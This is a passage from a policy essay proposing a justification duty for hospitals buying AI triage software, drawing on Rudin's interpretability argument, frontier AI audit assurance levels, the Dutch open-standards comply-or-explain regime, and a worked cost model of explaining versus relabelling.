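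The contrast between waivers and determinations also holds. The same agencies used both under the same memo, and they overwhelmingly chose determinations, which took less work and lifted more of the safeguards. That is good evidence of how organisations respond when a rule is easy to avoid, but it doesn't show how many of the 110 determinations were wrong.

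## A justification duty for AI deployers, worked through

A deployer can satisfy both US federal policy and the EU AI Act without explaining why it passed over a better-assured system. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposed a rule that would close part of this gap by prohibiting the deployment of a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A black box is a model that people can't follow because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model has a form people can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules.

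Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict rearrest from more than 130 facts about each person. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well. The rules also leave less room for clerical errors. If staff enter 1% of the facts wrongly, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake. But a company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy, so Rudin saw no way to displace products like COMPAS except through policy.

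A weaker version of the proposal would let organisations introduce black boxes if they reported how accurate interpretable methods were. They would have to try those methods, and outsiders could judge whether the black box's extra accuracy was worth having. Rudin warned that the stronger version, applied too broadly, could drive companies away from areas where machine learning might help.

The proposal has had little visible effect on the law since then. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restated it as a burden on the deployer to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Under that rule, according to the paper, deployers would rarely, if ever, use black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Neither OMB's memo nor the AI Act adopted either version. The technology has also moved towards the cases where Rudin's argument is weakest. Simple models match complicated ones mainly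 on structured data, such as age, pulse and blood pressure. Software that reads a nurse's free-text notes is much harder to replace with a few rules.

An interpretable system doesn't always have better evidence of safety than an opaque one. A three-rule triage model that doctors can read in full might never have been tested on patients, while a large neural network might have years of trial results. A duty concerned with safety should require deployers to present their evidence, and should count interpretability as an advantage because it makes errors easier to find.

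### Grading the evidence

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The costs are their rough estimates, and the last column gives what they expected as of January 2026.

| Level | Length of audit | What the auditors can examine | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, from outside, plus some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
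| 2, moderate | Months | Internal documents, samples of test logs, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

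Level 1 auditors can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but they take much of what the company says on trust. Only a level 4 audit is meant to catch a determined and well-funded attempt to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also want governments to require audits of the AI they buy, with stronger requirements in fields such as health and defence.

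The levels measure how confident an auditor can be, not how safe a system is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The levels also apply to companies as a whole. A hospital that buys triage software built on a frontier model would learn something about theft and misuse from the developer's level 2 audit, but little about how often the software misses a heart attack. The hospital needs tests of the finished product on patients like its own to find that out.

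Outside auditing is growing quickly. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. However, *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) also reports that METR's inquiry into one hacking incident used computing credits that OpenAI paid for. A hospital reading an auditor's report needs to know who chose the auditor and who paid for the audit.

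### The Dutch list of open standards

The Netherlands uses comply-or-explain to steer public bodies that buy technology. Since 2008, central government bodies have had to ask suppliers for the relevant open standards on an official list. An open standard is a technical specification anyone can use freely, such as PDF. The duty later spread to municipalities and other authorities, and it covers purchases of at least €50,000, according to the trade magazine Computable. A body called Forum Standaardisatie assesses standards for the list, which had 42 entries in 2025.

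A buyer may leave out a standard if too few suppliers offer it, if the resulting product wouldn't be safe or reliable enough, or for another especially weighty reason. The buyer must record the reason internally and account for its compliance in its annual report.

The latest annual monitor, *Open standaarden bij aanbestedingen 2025* (Bosma, de Groot and Gunsing, 2026), covers 70 calls for bids from 2025. Two experts decided which standards were relevant to each purchase and whether the buyer had asked for them. Buyers requested 534 of 1,080 relevant standards, or 49%. The average call requested about one of four relevant standards in 2013 and between seven and eight of fifteen in 2025. Buyers now ask for far more standards, but the share of relevant standards they request has hovered around half since 2018.

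The duty to explain has done worse. Of the 70 purchases, 66 left out at least one relevant standard and so required an explanation. The researchers found few explanations in the ministries' annual reports, which mostly described procedures. The education ministry reported no departures. But the sample included that ministry, and the only two complete requests from central government came from the defence and agriculture ministries, so by the researchers' count the education ministry had left out at least one relevant standard. It may have disagreed about which standards were relevant, or had reasons on file, but nobody outside the ministry can check.

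De Groot (2025), in *Monitor Open Standaarden 2025*, gives several reasons for the stagnation. Many buyers don't know which standards apply. Some fear that large suppliers won't bid if the tender demands those standards. Almost nobody supervises or enforces the policy. In terms of the earlier model, *q* is close to zero, and a buyer who ignores the list also avoids *c*, because it can leave out the explanation.

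Removing the option to explain hasn't solved this. For eight entries on the list, mostly for email and internet security, Dutch authorities have agreed on target dates after which nobody may depart from the standard. Between 2021 and 2025, buyers still requested seven of the eight less than half the time, although requests for one of those have since risen above half. But buyers requested two information security standards more than 80% of the time. Those two are part of the government's basic security rules, and the monitor counts them as requested whenever a buyer demands compliance with those rules. A default seems to work best when it is already in the paperwork buyers use.

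The monitor has no comparison group, and it counts requests rather than what suppliers deliver. It has probably improved some purchases through informal argument. The researchers send buyers their draft verdicts, and one joint municipal body decided in response to name the standards explicitly in future. Other buyers questioned the use of a verdict that came after they had awarded the contract. In February 2026 the responsible minister conceded in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), that public bodies weren't meeting the agreements. The government is now exploring whether to review purchases beforehand.

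### A rule for hospitals

Nobody has enacted the rule below, which combines features of the earlier cases. The time limits and percentages are starting points that a government would have to test.

**Covered uses.** The rule names a few uses, such as ranking emergency patients, and applies whenever the software's output reaches decision-makers before they decide. The short list leaves out office-assistant software, and the broad test avoids the US dispute over whether AI was "a principal basis" for a decision. A hospital that thinks its software falls outside the rule must file its reasons in the same register as everyone else, so that claiming an exemption doesn't become an easy way to avoid the rule, as determinations were for US agencies.

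A public body with its own budget keeps a list of better-assured products for each use. Each entry gives the version, the patients it suits, the evidence and an expiry date. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an institution to provide accreditation, funding and independence, which might also be able to keep this list. It objects that AI safety claims still rely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. The public body should also be able to add free models on its own initiative, since nobody would pay to list something like Rudin's three rules.

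**What the hospital must show.** A hospital files one line if it buys a listed product or finds no listed product for its use. If it chooses an unlisted product when a listed one is available, it must file an analysis of alternatives before signing the contract. The hospital chooses its criteria before it sees any bids, then compares its preferred product with the three closest listed ones. The comparison covers missed emergencies, false alarms, cost, who ran the tests, and results for groups such as children.

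The hospital also runs its preferred product and one listed product on the same year of its own patient records, and reports both results. This requirement borrows from Rudin's weaker proposal. At least one piece of evidence must come from someone the vendor neither employed nor selected. If a vendor refuses to share its test results, the reviewer assumes they are unfavourable. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar inference when a company denies auditors access without good reason.

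The European rule on hospital-made devices doesn't accept price as a justification, but the duty on AI deployers should accept it in some cases. A small hospital that can't afford any listed product might otherwise have no software. The hospital would have to show what its patients gain from the saving.

Permission lasts 18 months and ends early if the vendor replaces the underlying model. To renew it, the hospital reports how many emergencies the software missed and compares the number with its forecast.

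**The reviewer.** A health regulator employs emergency doctors and statisticians to read the filings and funds their work with a flat levy on vendors. Hospitals can't choose their reviewer. The regulator reads a random share of the justifications and a sample of the claims that software falls outside the rule. It has 30 days to refuse a purchase, after which the hospital may go ahead. It also interviews a few hospitals that bought listed products and asks whether they would have preferred a different product. These interviews would help measure reflexive compliance, which is rarely measured.

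**Publication.** The hospital publishes its comparison and its reasons, and the regulator publishes its decision. Vendors may ask to keep details such as security weaknesses private, but the published version must identify the kind of material withheld. A product can't stay on the list if its sales contract stops hospitals from publishing test results.

A hospital that misclassifies its software as exempt, but claims the exemption openly, gets a deadline to comply. One that filed nothing, or that described the software one way to the regulator and another way to the vendor, faces a penalty larger than the money it saved. Vendors give the regulator their customer lists, so it can find hospitals missing from the register. A heavy fine on a public hospital would take money from patient care, so the regulator might instead suspend the software and name the executive who signed for it.

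### The rule in figures

Suppose the less-assured triage product is worth $400,000 more to the hospital than the best listed one (*B*). The comparison costs $30,000 to prepare (*c*), and a refusal would cost the hospital $1 million (*L*). All of these figures are invented. If the regulator refuses 5% of justifications, the expected cost of explaining is:

30,000 + 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 80,000

The hospital explains and carries on. If the chance of refusal rises to 50%, the expected cost rises to $530,000, which is more than *B*, so the hospital buys the listed product.

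But the hospital may also be able to call its software a scheduling aid. Suppose this costs $10,000 to arrange (*e*), the regulator catches 2% of such cases (*r*), and getting caught costs $1 million (*M*). The expected cost of relabelling is then only $30,000, so the hospital relabels the software instead.

A hospital with sound reasons is also tempted to relabel. Even if its chance of refusal is only 5%, explaining honestly would cost it $80,000, compared with $30,000 for relabeling.

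| Hospital's reasons | Chance of refusal | Chance of catching a relabelling | Cost of explaining | Cost of relabelling | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 2% | $530,000 | $30,000 | Relabels |
| Sound | 5% | 2% | $80,000 | $30,000 | Relabels |
| Weak | 50% | 40% | $530,000 | $410,000 | Buys the listed product |
| Sound | 5% | 40% | $80,000 | $410,000 | Explains and carries on |

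The regulator therefore has to deter relabelling before it tightens review. While relabelling costs $30,000, stricter review doesn't change what hospitals buy and only leads them to take their systems off the register. Once the regulator catches more than 7% of relabelled systems, hospitals with sound reasons do better by explaining. To deter hospitals with weak reasons, it has to catch more than 39%, or 13% if *M* is $3 million. The regulator can realistically reach these rates for hospitals that file nothing by using customer lists. Misleading descriptions are harder to detect, because someone has to find out how nurses use the software.

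Refusals also have to depend on the merit of the justification. If the regulator refused half of all justifications regardless of merit, a hospital that had found a product better than any on the list would give it up.

The regulator doesn't have to read every justification. A hospital's chance of refusal is the share of justifications the regulator reads multiplied by the chance that a reader would reject the hospital's. If the regulator reads 62.5% of them, and its readers reject 80% of weak cases and 8% of sound ones, the chances of refusal are 50% and 5%, as in the table. If it reads only 20%, a weak case has a 16% chance of refusal, explaining costs $190,000, and the hospital carries on. At these rejection rates, the regulator needs to read just over 46% to make weak cases unprofitable. Reading that many is expensive, which is a reason to keep the list of covered uses short.

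The comparison may also lower *B*, the cheaper product's extra value. If *B* falls to $60,000, even a 5% chance of refusal is enough. The model also leaves out the many hospital managers who would do the right thing without any threat.

### Objections to the rule

**There is no agreed measure of assurance.** Audit levels describe how thorough an audit was, and a legal definition may help even less. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, defines mitigation of catastrophic risk as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Almost any developer could claim to meet that standard.

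The list-keeper only has to judge whether one triage product has clearly stronger evidence than another for the same patients, which doesn't require a universal scale. If one product has better trials and the other has a better record with children, the list-keeper can list both, and a hospital may choose either without explanation. The EU's guidelines on plasticisers similarly call for a structured comparison but give no formula. Such comparisons work for triage, where a hospital can count missed emergencies, but much less well for a general assistant that staff use for hundreds of purposes. The rule therefore shouldn't cover general assistants until someone finds a sensible way to compare them.

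The list could also favor whatever is easiest to test. A product with five studies of old records could get a place ahead of one with a single careful trial in a working emergency department. The list-keeper can reduce this risk by giving more weight to live trials, but it will sometimes get the balance wrong.

**Models change faster than lists.** A Dutch open standard can stay the same for years, but Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems evolve faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues think parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. This can happen even if the model itself stays the same, because a vendor might relax a filter, connect a new tool or send some requests to a cheaper model.

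Expiry dates and version numbers help, but they could also encourage vendors to keep selling old versions, as the EU's transition rules do. It would be better to let vendors make small updates if the new version passes automated tests that the list-keeper keeps secret. Large changes would need a new entry, and the old version would stay listed for a few months in the meantime. If a product changes so often that no test result stays valid for a month, it is fair to leave it off the list, because the hospital can't know what it is buying.

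**AI can write plausible justifications at almost no cost.** This undermines the signal that Stephenson saw in a long, polished explanation, but it does less damage to the rule itself. If *c* falls from $30,000 to $1,000, explaining costs $51,000 for a sound case and $501,000 for a weak one. Both hospitals still make the same choice, because the difference between their costs comes from the reviewer.

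Reviewers may get worse at telling weak cases from strong ones. A language model can tailor an empty explanation to a particular hospital, so it no longer looks like boilerplate. If reviewers then catch only 40% of weak cases instead of 80%, the chance of refusal falls from 50% to 25%. Explaining a weak case costs about $251,000 and becomes worthwhile again. The regulator should therefore give little weight to prose and ask for evidence that is harder to invent, such as the raw results of the side-by-side test, a statement from the outside evaluator, and a short interview with the person who chose the product.

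Reviewers can use AI too. The Dutch monitor tried it in 2025, using one prompt to identify the standards relevant to a purchase and another to check whether the documents required them. De Groot considered the results promising enough to develop a tool that would serve as a third assessor alongside the two human experts. Such a tool can quickly find a missing row in a comparison, but it can't verify from the document whether the test took place.

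Machine-written reasons also remove one of the main benefits of a justification duty. In Liu's experiment with Chinese judges, delegating the writing reinforced bias. A hospital manager who asks a chatbot to defend a decision already made may not think about the alternatives. The interview would partly address this, because the manager would have to understand the comparison well enough to answer questions about it.

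**The duty favors established companies.** A level 1 audit costs about as much as the whole benefit in the worked example. If each hospital had to commission its own, *c* alone would stop nearly every departure. The vendor should therefore pay for general testing and spread the cost across its customers. A $450,000 audit divided among 50 customers costs each one $9,000. But a start-up with two customers can't spread the cost that widely, and its product may be better than anything on the list.

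The list-keeper could lend start-ups a standard set of test records and pay for their first outside evaluation. Hospitals could also run limited trials in which the software ranks patients silently while nurses work as usual. If the results were good, the product would join the list, and the next hospital wouldn't need to justify buying it. These trials need a fixed end date, or "pilots" will become another way to avoid the rule. Even with this help, established companies would keep some advantage. The public gets better evidence in return, but an unknown number of companies may be kept out of the market.

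### When to ban or license instead

In the worked example, half of the weak cases that reach the regulator still get through. This may be tolerable for triage software, because the hospital can notice the problem, switch products and report what happened, but not for a system whose failure could kill thousands of people. A licence is better for such a system, because the operator can't start until a regulator has read and accepted its safety case. Every application needs a competent reader, so licensing suits a few very dangerous systems better than thousands of hospital purchases.

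A licence also works better when *B* is very large. If going ahead is worth $10 billion to a frontier developer and the chance of refusal is 50%, a refusal would have to cost the developer about $20 billion to change its decision. Few regulators could impose such a loss after the fact, but a licensing regulator can stop the developer by withholding permission.

A ban makes more sense than a justification duty when hardly any reason could be good enough. If a government would never accept software sending emergency patients home before a member of staff has seen them, it shouldn't invite hospitals to argue for it. A ban may also be preferable when reviewers can't tell good reasons from bad ones, because the duty would then cost money without improving the choice. In that case, the government should be confident that the banned option is usually worse. If it isn't, it should pay for trials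 first.
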